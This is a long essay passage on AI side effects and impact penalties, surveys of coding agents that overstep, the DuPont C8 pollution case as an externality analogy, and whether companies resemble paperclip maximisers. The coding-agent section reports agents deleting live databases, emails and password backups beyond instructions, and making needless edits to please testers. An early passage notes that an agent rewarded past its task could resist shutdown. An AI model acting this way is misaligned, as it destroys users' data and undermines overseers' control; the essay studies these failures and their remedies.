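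They also pointed out that undoing an earlier action can be good, like closing the front door, or bad, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A step-by-step baseline removes the incentive for both, while a never-acted baseline encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested keeping the never-acted baseline and continuing to reward the agent for as long as the vase was safe. But an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

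The size of a side effect is a poor guide to how harmful it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the total mass of waste. Suppose one process releases ten kilograms of oxygen an hour and another releases one kilogram of poison. The penalty favours the second process, and changing the penalty's weight can't correct this, because a heavier penalty only brings the plant closer to shutting down. A tax on the poison would work better, but somebody would have to know that it was poisonous. The same penalty on mass would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

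Greater intelligence could make the penalty less useful. In a chaotic world, almost any movement eventually changes the weather somewhere. An agent that could predict such effects would find that every action had a large impact, so it might do nothing.

The right weight can also be hard to find. In the vase example, any weight above 0.25 works, because the detour has no impact. Suppose instead that carrying the box changes the other attainable values by 32 on either route, and breaking the vase adds 4. The detour is now worth 9 − 32λ and staying put is worth 0, so the robot does its job safely only if λ is between 0.25 and about 0.28. A designer who starts at 1 and lowers the weight in steps of 0.1 will see the robot stand still at 0.3 and break the vase at 0.2.

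Lindner and colleagues suggested that the agent ask a person when the penalty is high, instead of weighing the penalty against the reward. Today's coding agents offer some evidence that asking helps.

### Coding agents that do too much

A language model doesn't need random goals to identify a password file as important, because its training data includes a great deal about password files. Yet agents built on language models still destroy things that nobody asked them to touch. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a 2026 paper on insuring such agents, describes two cases. In 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In 2026 an agent called OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. According to the paper, she said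 the agent had lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this behaviour with 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs. In one test, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two project files, two junk files and an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products they tried deleted the passwords. Across the benchmark, agents overstepped in about 11% of runs.

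How often the model overstepped depended heavily on the software around it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks on average, so asking didn't seem to reduce task completion much, though Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

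Wording mattered too, but less reliably. In 76 selected scenarios, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate from 0–3.9% to 15.8–21.1%, depending on the model. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Other tests find a similar problem at different rates. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures of the job caused more of this than malicious instructions did. More reasoning didn't consistently help, but checking with the user before finishing could. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* that agents writing code almost never deleted files without being asked. But on tasks that involved moving or deleting files, two of the products, using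 models from 2025, made unrequested deletions in 8% to 24% of cases. Guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour of all kinds by 52% for one product and 32% for the other. They also helped the agents complete more of their tasks, whereas the SafeLife penalty nearly always made agents worse at theirs.

Some of this damage resembles the broken vase, because the agent sacrifices something the request didn't mention in order to complete the request more fully. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes agents that are asked to "mirror" two folders without being told which is the true copy, and that delete files from one because they are missing from the other. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) separates avoidable damage from necessary damage, much as Krakovna and colleagues did with the vase and the omelette. It calls an outcome unintended only if, among other conditions, a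 careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it.

Agents also make changes that nobody needs. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents reviewing code with no faults nearly always changed something, but stopped when an outside checking program found nothing wrong. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that on one set of programs, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it had said no change was needed. The testers kept prompting it to continue, so it may have been trying to please them.

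Other accidents are plain mistakes. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had deleted their files, and one lost nearly everything on his Mac during a cleanup. OpenAI explained that the model sometimes tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. An impact penalty wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent would have calculated the penalty for the folder it thought it was deleting. OpenAI's system card, as quoted on nocode.tech, also describes a more general cause, "overeagerness to complete the task" combined with reading instructions too permissively.

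Developers have mostly responded with training, clearer instructions and limits on what an agent can access. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to treat a request such as "clean the folder" as permission to destroy data. It scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the previous model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), however, adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the penalty weight as mistakes occur.

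Instructions can prevent a particular mistake. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an out-of-date instruction file. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped this completely. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 38 in which the model had ignored an instruction. These reports can't show how often instructions succeed, but they do show that a written rule isn't enough to protect the only copy of something.

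A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files, works whether the agent is overeager or mistaken. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol happened when the model had full access and no sandbox. A sandbox doesn't protect the files the agent needs for its work, so those need backups that the agent can't reach. A person who has to approve each command may still miss a deletion, because the text of a command doesn't always show which files it will delete.

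## DuPont and C8: profit with the pollution left out

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont's Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, used a toxic chemical called C8, which escaped into the air, the Ohio River and local drinking water. The AI in Lindner and colleagues' imaginary chemical plant released poison because nobody had told it which waste was poisonous, but DuPont's own scientists knew that C8 was toxic. In 1984 DuPont's managers decided against an incinerator that would have cost about $1 million a year to run.

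### Pigou's factory

Harm like this is an externality, a cost that the company's prices leave out. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples is a factory in a crowded neighbourhood that deprives the people next door of daylight and some of their health. He called such effects "uncharged disservices". The owner doesn't pay for them, so they don't reduce the factory's profit.

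Suppose a factory's owner can run it as it is, fit a filter for $2 million a year, or close it. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Choice | Profit | Harm to neighbours | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a filter | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Run with a filter | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Close | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An owner who maximises profit runs the factory without a filter, although the neighbours lose more than the owner gains. If the government charges a tax equal to the harm, the last column becomes the owner's profit, and the owner fits the filter. The tax works like an impact penalty on a robot, except that it applies only to harm, not to every change. It works even if the owner doesn't care about the neighbours, but somebody has to measure the harm.

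Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists who followed Pigou looked at only one side of the problem. Stopping the smoke harms the factory, just as the smoke harms the neighbours, so the aim should be to avoid the harm as cheaply as possible. If the neighbours could all move away at a cost of $1 million a year, and the factory then ran without a filter, the total would be $5 million − $1 million = $4 million a year, compared with $2 million under the tax.

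Coase also argued that people might solve the problem without a tax. The filter saves the neighbours $7 million and costs the owner $2 million, so both sides gain if the neighbours pay the owner $4 million to fit it. If bargaining is free and the law is clear about who has the right to do what, the two sides should agree on the cheapest solution, and the law then affects only who pays for it.

Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free and spent much of the article on what to do when it isn't. Parkersburg was an extreme case, because about 70,000 people had an interest in paying for DuPont's incinerator but had never heard of the chemical it would have burned.

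### What DuPont knew, and when

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), law professor Roy Shapira and finance professor Luigi Zingales reconstruct DuPont's decisions from thousands of internal documents that came out in court. They first circulated the study as a working paper in 2017.

C8, also called PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), is named for its eight carbon atoms. It stabilises the reaction that produces Teflon, the non-stick coating, and DuPont bought it from 3M until 2001. C8 is one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". It resists heat and water, which makes it useful in a factory, but it doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it, about 770 tonnes.

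DuPont learned of the danger gradually:

- By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In 1978 its physician noted raised liver enzymes in the blood of Parkersburg workers, and a year later its laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs.
- By the end of the 1970s, it knew that C8 persists and accumulates in the body.
- In 1981, 3M reported eye and nostril defects in the unborn young of exposed rats. DuPont monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had defects of the eyes or nostrils. It moved its female staff away from C8 but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours.
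- In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant, and found C8 in it.

The 1981 fear about birth defects seems to have been mistaken. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Birth Defects* (2011) found no probable link between C8 and birth defects. But DuPont didn't know that in 1981, when it thought the danger serious enough to protect its own workers.

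The water samples led to a meeting at headquarters in May 1984, where the heads of DuPont's business units discussed whether to stop using C8, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. DuPont kept using C8 without burning the waste, and later more than doubled production.

### Illness and settlements

C8 turned up in six local water supplies in 2002. Residents' blood contained an average of 83 micrograms of C8 per litre, compared with 2 to 5 in the United States as a whole, according to the Vermont Department of Health.

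In 2004 DuPont settled a class action over the drinking water and agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, study the chemical's effects. The plaintiffs' lawyers used part of the settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and about 65,000 took part. By 2012 the panel had found a "probable link", meaning that a connection was more likely than not, between C8 and six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found no such link for the other cancers it considered, which is some reassurance that the panel wasn't blaming C8 indiscriminately.

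About 3,500 people with these diseases then sued. After losing several test cases, DuPont settled the rest in 2017 for $670.7 million. By then it had also paid a reported $107 million for the class action, about $350 million for the health study and medical monitoring, and $16.5 million to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to report what it knew.

DuPont moved its C8 business into a new company, Chemours, in 2015, and settlements over PFAS have continued since. In 2023 Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another DuPont successor, agreed to pay $1.185 billion to public water systems. In June 2026 Chemours reached a federal settlement worth about $450 million, which lets it keep making PFAS. The settlement includes $280 million for clean drinking water and $60 million for pollution controls at a plant in West Virginia, but only $22.5 million as a penalty (Daly, 2026, *US says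 chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'*).

In September 2026 the companies settled with North Carolina. Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) covers the state and 11 local bodies, while Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC* gives a higher total in its title.

### The price of an incinerator

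According to the memo of the 1984 meeting, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales convert all later sums to their value in 1984, because a company can invest money it doesn't have to pay yet. They use a rate of 5.6% after inflation, which makes $1 million a year for ever worth just under $18 million. The incinerator would therefore have cost $18.8 million in all.

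They estimate the harm at $369 million. They count only the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and the six conditions the panel identified, value a life at $3.6 million in 1984 money, and leave out environmental damage. Giving up C8 altogether would have cost DuPont about $1.1 billion in lost profit.

| Option in 1984 | Cost to DuPont ($ million) | Harm to neighbours ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
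| Stop using C8 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Use C8 and burn the waste | 18.8 | 0, if the incinerator works perfectly |
| Use C8 without the incinerator | Whatever it expects to pay in penalties | 369 |

For society, the incinerator is clearly the best option, even if some of the figures are wrong. Shapira and Zingales call their estimate of the harm ultraconservative, which is doubtful for kidney cancer. They start from three new cases a year per 10,000 people, well above the usual American rate, and assume that C8 doubled that rate throughout the area. But even if the true harm were a tenth of their figure, it would be about twice the cost of the incinerator. At their figure, the incinerator would be worth buying if it prevented just over 5% of the harm.

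DuPont's shareholders would pay for that harm only through penalties. By 2017 these totalled about $1.1 billion, but most of the money was due decades after the decision. Discounted at 9.8%, the 1984 rate on US Treasury bills, the $670.7 million paid in 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984, and the roughly $470 million from 2005 about $66 million. Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million.

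If *p* is the chance of ever having to pay, leaving the incinerator out is cheaper for shareholders when

$$100\,p<18.8,\qquad\text{that is, when } p<0.19$$

So polluting made financial sense unless managers saw at least a 19% chance that the company would be held liable. Stopping production would have lost money even if liability were certain, since it meant giving up $1.1 billion to save $100 million.

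The 19% threshold depends on simplifications, several of which understate how profitable polluting was. The calculation assumes that the incinerator would have saved DuPont all the penalties, although the plant had already been releasing C8 for 33 years. If it had saved only half, the threshold would be 38%. Using the ten-year Treasury rate on the day of the meeting, 13.5%, would raise the threshold from 19% to about 27%. Adding all the later settlements, from 2023 and 2026, would lower it to about 12 or 13%, but this overstates their effect because they also cover other chemicals and other plants.

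### A rational choice

We don't know how likely DuPont's managers thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that the managers probably put the chance below 19%, because the company was caught only through a run of unlikely events. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who took on DuPont, normally defended chemical manufacturers and knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers paid for a huge health study when they could have kept more of the money. If four independent events each had an even chance of happening, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

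That figure is the chance of DuPont being caught in this particular way. Its overall chance of being caught must be higher, since another lawyer or state could have started the process. Evidence about the whole industry is more persuasive. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks they had kept secret, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. A manager in 1984 would have had good reason to think that companies that kept such risks secret were usually not caught.

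Shapira and Zingales therefore conclude that polluting "may very well have been" the best decision for shareholders, and they reject the idea that it was an oversight. The managers had the water samples and a price for the incinerator. Directors' bonuses depended on earnings, and executives held options on about 1.5 million shares, so both groups had personal reasons to protect profits.

The evidence that DuPont's managers knowingly traded health for money is weaker. The memo records a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", and Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents don't show a conscious decision to harm anyone. They emphasise that insiders called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but they date the phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so it may not show what anyone expected in May 1984. Their calculation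 shows that a manager who cared only about shareholders would have made the same choice, but not that anyone at DuPont did the calculation.

DuPont could have paid for the incinerator with 1% or less of its Teflon profits, which were $100 million to $200 million a year. As with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, most of the damage came from the last small gain in the objective, which for DuPont was profit. Decisions like this lead some people to call a company a misaligned AI, though here people made the decision and could have made a different one.

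### How secrecy weakened every check

A company that ignores harm to its neighbours usually faces lawsuits, regulators and damage to its reputation. With C8, all three checks failed for decades because each depended on information that DuPont controlled. That shared dependence kept lawsuits from making up for the regulators' failure in the way many people expect.

Secrecy helped protect DuPont from lawsuits over C8, because people can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The company's lawyers held workshops on what employees should not write down, and in 1994 recipients of one memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. When company scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 in 1991, executives preferred to "do the study after we are sued". The secret came out because the Tennants, a farming family, sued after their cattle drank from a creek near a DuPont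 landfill and died. They might never have sued if the company had lined the landfill.

Bilott then found a passing reference to the chemical among tens of thousands of pages. He could make sense of it because 3M had recently announced that it would stop making C8, after one of its employees reported concerns to the regulator. No DuPont employee had done the same. One later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

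Regulators depended on DuPont's own reports. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, treated chemicals already in use as safe unless there was evidence of a substantial risk. DuPont and 3M held most of the evidence about C8, and reporting it could only endanger a profitable product. DuPont's reports also used several names for C8, such as APFO and FC-143, which made the reports harder to connect.

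DuPont's own guideline for safe drinking water was one part of C8 per billion, roughly the smallest amount it could detect. After the Tennants sued, the company and the state regulator appointed a joint team, which set a new limit of 150 parts per billion. The water now met the limit without being any cleaner, which was closer to reward hacking than to a side effect. The team's leader destroyed her notes, but a judge had her deleted files recovered, and they showed that she too had originally favoured a limit of one part per billion.

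People also moved between DuPont and the agencies that oversaw it. The state official who signed the agreement with DuPont later joined the consultants the company hired to carry it out, and DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with regulators. A chemist at a state agency near Parkersburg would have had few places other than DuPont to look for a better-paid job. Shapira and Zingales don't claim that anyone was bribed.

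The damage to DuPont's reputation came too late to matter to the people who made the decision. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no article that connected any director with the pollution. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book on sustainable business and later chaired Bank of America and Shell. DuPont was the largest employer around Parkersburg and a major advertiser. Local journalists wouldn't cover the story, and neighbours shunned the Tennants in their own church.

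### Pollution compared with profit

One company's records can't show how common such decisions are, but carbon dioxide emissions give some idea of how much harm company accounts leave out. In *Mandatory disclosure would reveal corporate carbon damages* (2023), Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer used data on about 15,000 listed companies. They multiplied each company's direct emissions by $190, the estimated damage from one more ton, and divided the result by the company's operating profit. For example, a company that emits 100,000 tons and makes a profit of $100 million would do $19 million of damage, or 19% of its profit.

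The average was about 44%, but the median was only 3.6%, according to the University of Mannheim (2023). A few very heavy polluters raise the average. A tax equal to the damage would take little of the typical company's profit, but some companies would lose more than their entire profit unless they cut emissions or raised prices.

Greenstone and his co-authors warn that their data can't be used to divide the blame between companies and their customers. The economist Paul Romer made a similar point to the Associated Press (2023), using his own move from New York to Boston as an example. Emissions from the removal van count against the removal company. If that put the company out of business, Romer would drive his belongings himself, and total emissions might be no lower.

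### Taxes, lawsuits, disclosure and bans

Each of the usual remedies for pollution changes a company's choice in a different way.

| Remedy | Effect on the company's choice | What it would have needed at Parkersburg |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Subtracts a charge for each pound released | Officials who knew about C8 and could estimate its harm |
| Liability | Subtracts the penalty, reduced by the chance of escaping it and by delay | Victims who could trace an illness to the plant |
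| Disclosure | Subtracts nothing directly, but lets other people respond | Insiders willing to talk, or records that survived |
| Ban or limit | Removes the polluting option | A regulator who knew what to ban and could check |

A tax would have worked best if someone outside DuPont had known what to tax. Even a charge based on a tenth of the estimated harm would have made the incinerator worthwhile. But C8 appeared in official files under several names, so nobody could set a tax on it.

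Shapira and Zingales doubt that higher penalties would strengthen liability much, because a larger penalty also gives a company more reason to hide the evidence, and no company can pay more than it is worth. If DuPont's managers had put the chance of paying at 5%, the penalty would have had to be worth $376 million in 1984 to deter them, nearly four times the actual figure.

Shapira and Zingales prefer to shorten the delay before polluters pay. If DuPont had made every payment ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of liability was below 7.4%. With payments twenty years earlier, the penalties would have been worth about $650 million and the threshold would have been 2.9%. (Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5%, which don't match their own interest rate.) Courts could get a similar effect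 by adding compound interest from the date of the harm, so that a company gains nothing by dragging out a case.

Disclosure makes the other remedies possible. Shapira and Zingales propose paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the United States already does for fraud against the government. At 15%, someone who revealed a billion-dollar liability would receive $150 million, which should outweigh most people's fear of losing a job. The two also suggest taxing settlements that require secrecy, because they hide information that later victims need.

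Regulators can ban a chemical without putting a price on kidney cancer, but they have to list what to ban, and the PFAS family has more than 12,000 known members. DuPont replaced C8 with GenX, another PFAS, which later turned up in drinking water in North Carolina. Banning such chemicals one at a time is like penalising a robot for each vase after it breaks. Shapira and Zingales would instead treat any chemical that persists in the environment as dangerous until its maker shows that it is safe. Europe's more cautious rules, however, have not solved the problem.

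Putting a price on pollution can work well when everyone knows what to measure, as it did with sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages lungs. A 1990 law capped the total that American power stations could emit. From 1995, the largest polluters needed a permit for each ton and could trade these permits. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't, which was close to the bargain Coase had in mind. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a plant without enough permits was automatically fined $2,000 for each ton it wasn't covered for. A violator was therefore almost certain to pay soon, whereas DuPont had a good chance of never paying and would have decades to wait if it did.

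Emissions from these power stations fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5.1 million in 2010, well below the cap of 8.95 million, and cutting them cost less than most forecasters had expected. Trading wasn't the only cause of the fall, because cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable further east, and stricter rules in the 2000s caused some of the later reductions.

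The permits also left out location. Emitting a ton used up one permit whether the plant stood in a desert or upwind of a city. Trading moved some emissions from western plants to eastern ones with many more people nearby, so the health benefit was smaller than it could have been with the same total emissions.

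## Are companies paperclip maximisers?

DuPont's managers kept a profitable product and left other people to bear the harm. Several writers think companies in general work this way, much like an AI with a badly chosen goal. Mishra (2025) makes the strongest version of this claim in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, writing that companies pursue profit with "ruthless, blind efficiency", whatever the damage. One writer used the comparison to dismiss the fear of AI, and another used it to argue that the fear is reasonable.

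### Chiang, Stross and Russell

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (December 2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls this missing ability "insight", and he realised that companies lack it too. The people who run them presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and pushes them to let the market decide what "good" means.

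Chiang concluded that the fear of superintelligence was sincere but gave little insight into AI. He argued that technology billionaires expect a machine to pursue its goal without restraint because they do so themselves. Chiang worried much more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later saw AI as a larger part of the danger, writing in a 2023 *New Yorker* article that "A.I. is dangerous inasmuch as it increases the power of capitalism" (quoted in Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine*, 2024).

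Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, gave the talk *Dude, you broke the future!* in the same month as Chiang's essay. Stross (2018) calls companies "very old, very slow AIs" and uses their history to guess how newer AI will behave. Whatever a company makes, it needs revenue, or it will go bust or a bigger company will buy it. Stross treats this as a case of instrumental convergence and says revenue is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals.

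Stross's breathing comparison weakens his argument, because mammals need enough air but don't try to breathe as much as possible. A need for revenue explains why companies with very different products all lobby for favourable laws, but it doesn't make them maximisers. Stross partly concedes this when he says that existing companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip maximiser, have several agendas, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Mishra makes a stronger claim in summarising the talk than Stross makes in it.

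Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues against giving machines fixed objectives, uses companies to make the danger credible. In a *Financial Times* column reprinted by the NZ Herald, he suggests thinking of the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system. He says people gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit, "and it has won". He argues that the industry functions as a machine, although its components are human.

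Chiang's inference is the weakest of the three. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked it in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that companies and a future superintelligence could both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but this likeness can't show that superintelligence will never exist. He compares Chiang's reasoning to saying that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant on Earth because stars are the real fusion power plants. He also points out that the worry didn't start with Silicon Valley billionaires, since Bostrom was at Oxford and Alexander thought Yudkowsky was living in Chicago.

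Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was discussing AI as a way to examine capitalism. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that fears about AI don't necessarily reflect a real threat, and his comparison with companies doesn't support that claim. If companies full of intelligent people can lack "insight", it becomes easier to believe that an intelligent machine could lack it too.

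In Alexander's example, the people who make up Facebook know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. This helps answer Pinker, who thought a brilliant machine would surely understand what people meant. Russell's use of the comparison therefore holds up, but only for part of the paperclip argument. Companies show that competence can go with indifference, but they are no evidence that anyone will build a machine without limits or that such a machine could overpower everyone.

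### What a contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, makes a more exact comparison, between a machine's reward function and a contract. Both specify what an agent will receive for which actions.

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the reward for every action in every possible situation. Hardly any contract does. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time. A court may also be unable to check some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate.

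Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see close parallels in AI, where designers overlook things, run out of time, or care about qualities that no known method can teach a machine. They conclude that a badly specified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so careful engineering alone won't remove the problem.

Yet people work under incomplete contracts every day without damaging what those contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that breaks a vase while moving boxes, and replace it with a human worker who is paid by the box. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round one because law and custom add an implied term against breaking it. Workers who break the vase may have to pay for it, lose their job, damage their reputation or feel guilty.

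Even a small chance of punishment can be enough to make the worker avoid the vase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns $1 a box, moves two fewer boxes a day if she walks round a $100 vase, and feels no guilt about breaking it. She should still walk round it if she thinks the chance of having to pay for it is above 2%. A robot whose reward counts only boxes ignores that risk, so it breaks the vase to move two more boxes.

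Copying a list of human customs into the robot wouldn't be enough, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But if the patients believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods, they may care about it more than anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to predict whether a community would condemn an action and to count that against it. Language models have since become much better at predicting this. But a model that predicts condemnation may still give it too little weight, as the coding agents that delete files show.

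A company is somewhere between the worker and the robot. It faces the same courts as the worker and has a reputation to lose, but it can't feel guilty. Its staff can, but they may feel that the decision was someone else's. A company's good behaviour therefore depends more than a person's on the chance of getting caught, which is why secrecy mattered so much in the case of C8.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call Google "also an artificial agent", but they don't describe it as having a single narrow goal. When its software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, the mistake offended users, advertisers, investors and employees. Google needs all of these groups, so it had reasons to avoid the mistake that were not built into the software. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving such software some of the information the company responds to, for instance by rewarding it for staff recruitment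 or penalising it for bad publicity. This would probably help with insults that make the news, but it would do little for people whom a company can harm without losing money.

They also borrow from economics the remedy of weakening the reward, which applies to companies as well as machines. Schools can pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, because the bonus would draw effort away from teaching that no test measures. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to invent faults. Tying directors' pay less closely to earnings would follow the same logic.

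### Whether companies maximise profit

Milton Friedman is the economist most often associated with the view that companies should maximise profit. In a 1970 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, he argued that executives work for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. But he also said that companies must keep to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". A company that followed Friedman's view would therefore not be a paperclip maximiser, because it would accept limits that don't serve its goal.

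How much those limits protect people depends on who sets them. Friedman's examples of misguided generosity included spending more on pollution control than the law requires or the company's interests justify. If no law covers a poison because nobody outside the company knows about it, only ethical custom restrains the company. Stross observes that companies also spend money on changing the law. A company that successfully lobbies for a weaker rule can then do more harm while obeying the law.

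Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenged Friedman in a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Many shareholders care about things besides money, and Friedman's answer was that they can give their profits to good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if repairing a harm costs no more than avoiding it. If a Walmart shareholder worries about mass shootings, for example, ending the shop's sales of high-capacity magazines may do far more good than donating the profit from them to a gun control campaign.

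Hart and Zingales also explain how a company can maximise profit even when most of its owners would prefer something else. Suppose each share is worth $100 if the company keeps its river clean and $110 if it pollutes, and that polluting does $40 of harm to strangers for every share. A shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to strangers as 30 cents would weigh a $12 loss against a $10 gain and vote to keep the river clean. Now a buyer who plans to pollute offers $105 a share. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell won't change the outcome, and that anyone who holds out may have to accept a lower price later. So they sell, and the company pollutes the river. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and propose letting shareholders vote on such policies.

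Both articles are mainly about what companies should do rather than what they do. Profit maximisation is a reasonable first approximation of how large listed companies behave under pressure from investors, but a poor one for a family bakery or a charity-owned firm. Managers also pursue their own pay, comfort and ambitions, sometimes at the shareholders' expense. A company therefore has several competing goals, but none of them need include keeping the neighbours' drinking water clean.

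### Intelligence, speed and copying

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also said he thought companies are not superintelligences. A company can do things no individual can, but its parts aren't integrated enough to count as one intellect, and it is worse than a single person at many tasks. He thought the same of the scientific community, since nobody can have a real-time conversation with it.

Russell, by contrast, told the *Financial Times* that the fossil-fuel industry had outwitted the rest of humanity because it was "a sort of a superintelligent entity". He was using a different standard of intelligence. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts companies, robots, nations and thermostats as agents, and treats an action as intelligent if it can be expected to achieve the agent's objectives. By that standard, a company that reliably makes money is intelligent even if it lacks other abilities.

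Bostrom's standard is the relevant one for the paperclip story, because the machine has to out-think people however they try to stop it. The fossil-fuel industry hasn't done that. It consists of many rival companies, some owned by governments, and it succeeded mostly by selling people energy they wanted. Some of the companies also paid to spread doubt about climate science, which fits Russell's description better, but such propaganda takes money more than superhuman intelligence.

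The differences in speed and copying are larger still. A company acts through meetings, contracts and building work, and its opponents work at the same pace. An AI might improve much faster. Bostrom also noted that copying an AI costs almost nothing once the hardware exists, whereas a company opening a second factory has to hire and train another workforce. Growing about a thousandfold would take ten years for a company that doubled in size every year, but ten days for a program that doubled its copies every day, provided that enough computers were available.

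These differences make companies a poor guide to how fast an AI could do harm. They also make two centuries of living with companies weaker evidence that society will have time to adjust to AI. Yudkowsky warned against a related mistake in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where a section headed "Anthropomorphic Capitalism" cautions against assuming that AIs will share the self-interest found in human economies. An AI does not need to be greedy to be productive or to do harm.

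### Staff, customers and the law

A paperclip maximiser has no lasting use for people, but a company needs them as staff and customers. Killing its customers would end its sales. Its staff have consciences, and they can refuse an order, resign or talk to a regulator. Chiang would answer that the market weakens those consciences, and the DuPont employees who kept quiet are evidence for his view. Staff still provide some protection, which a company would lose if machines replaced them.

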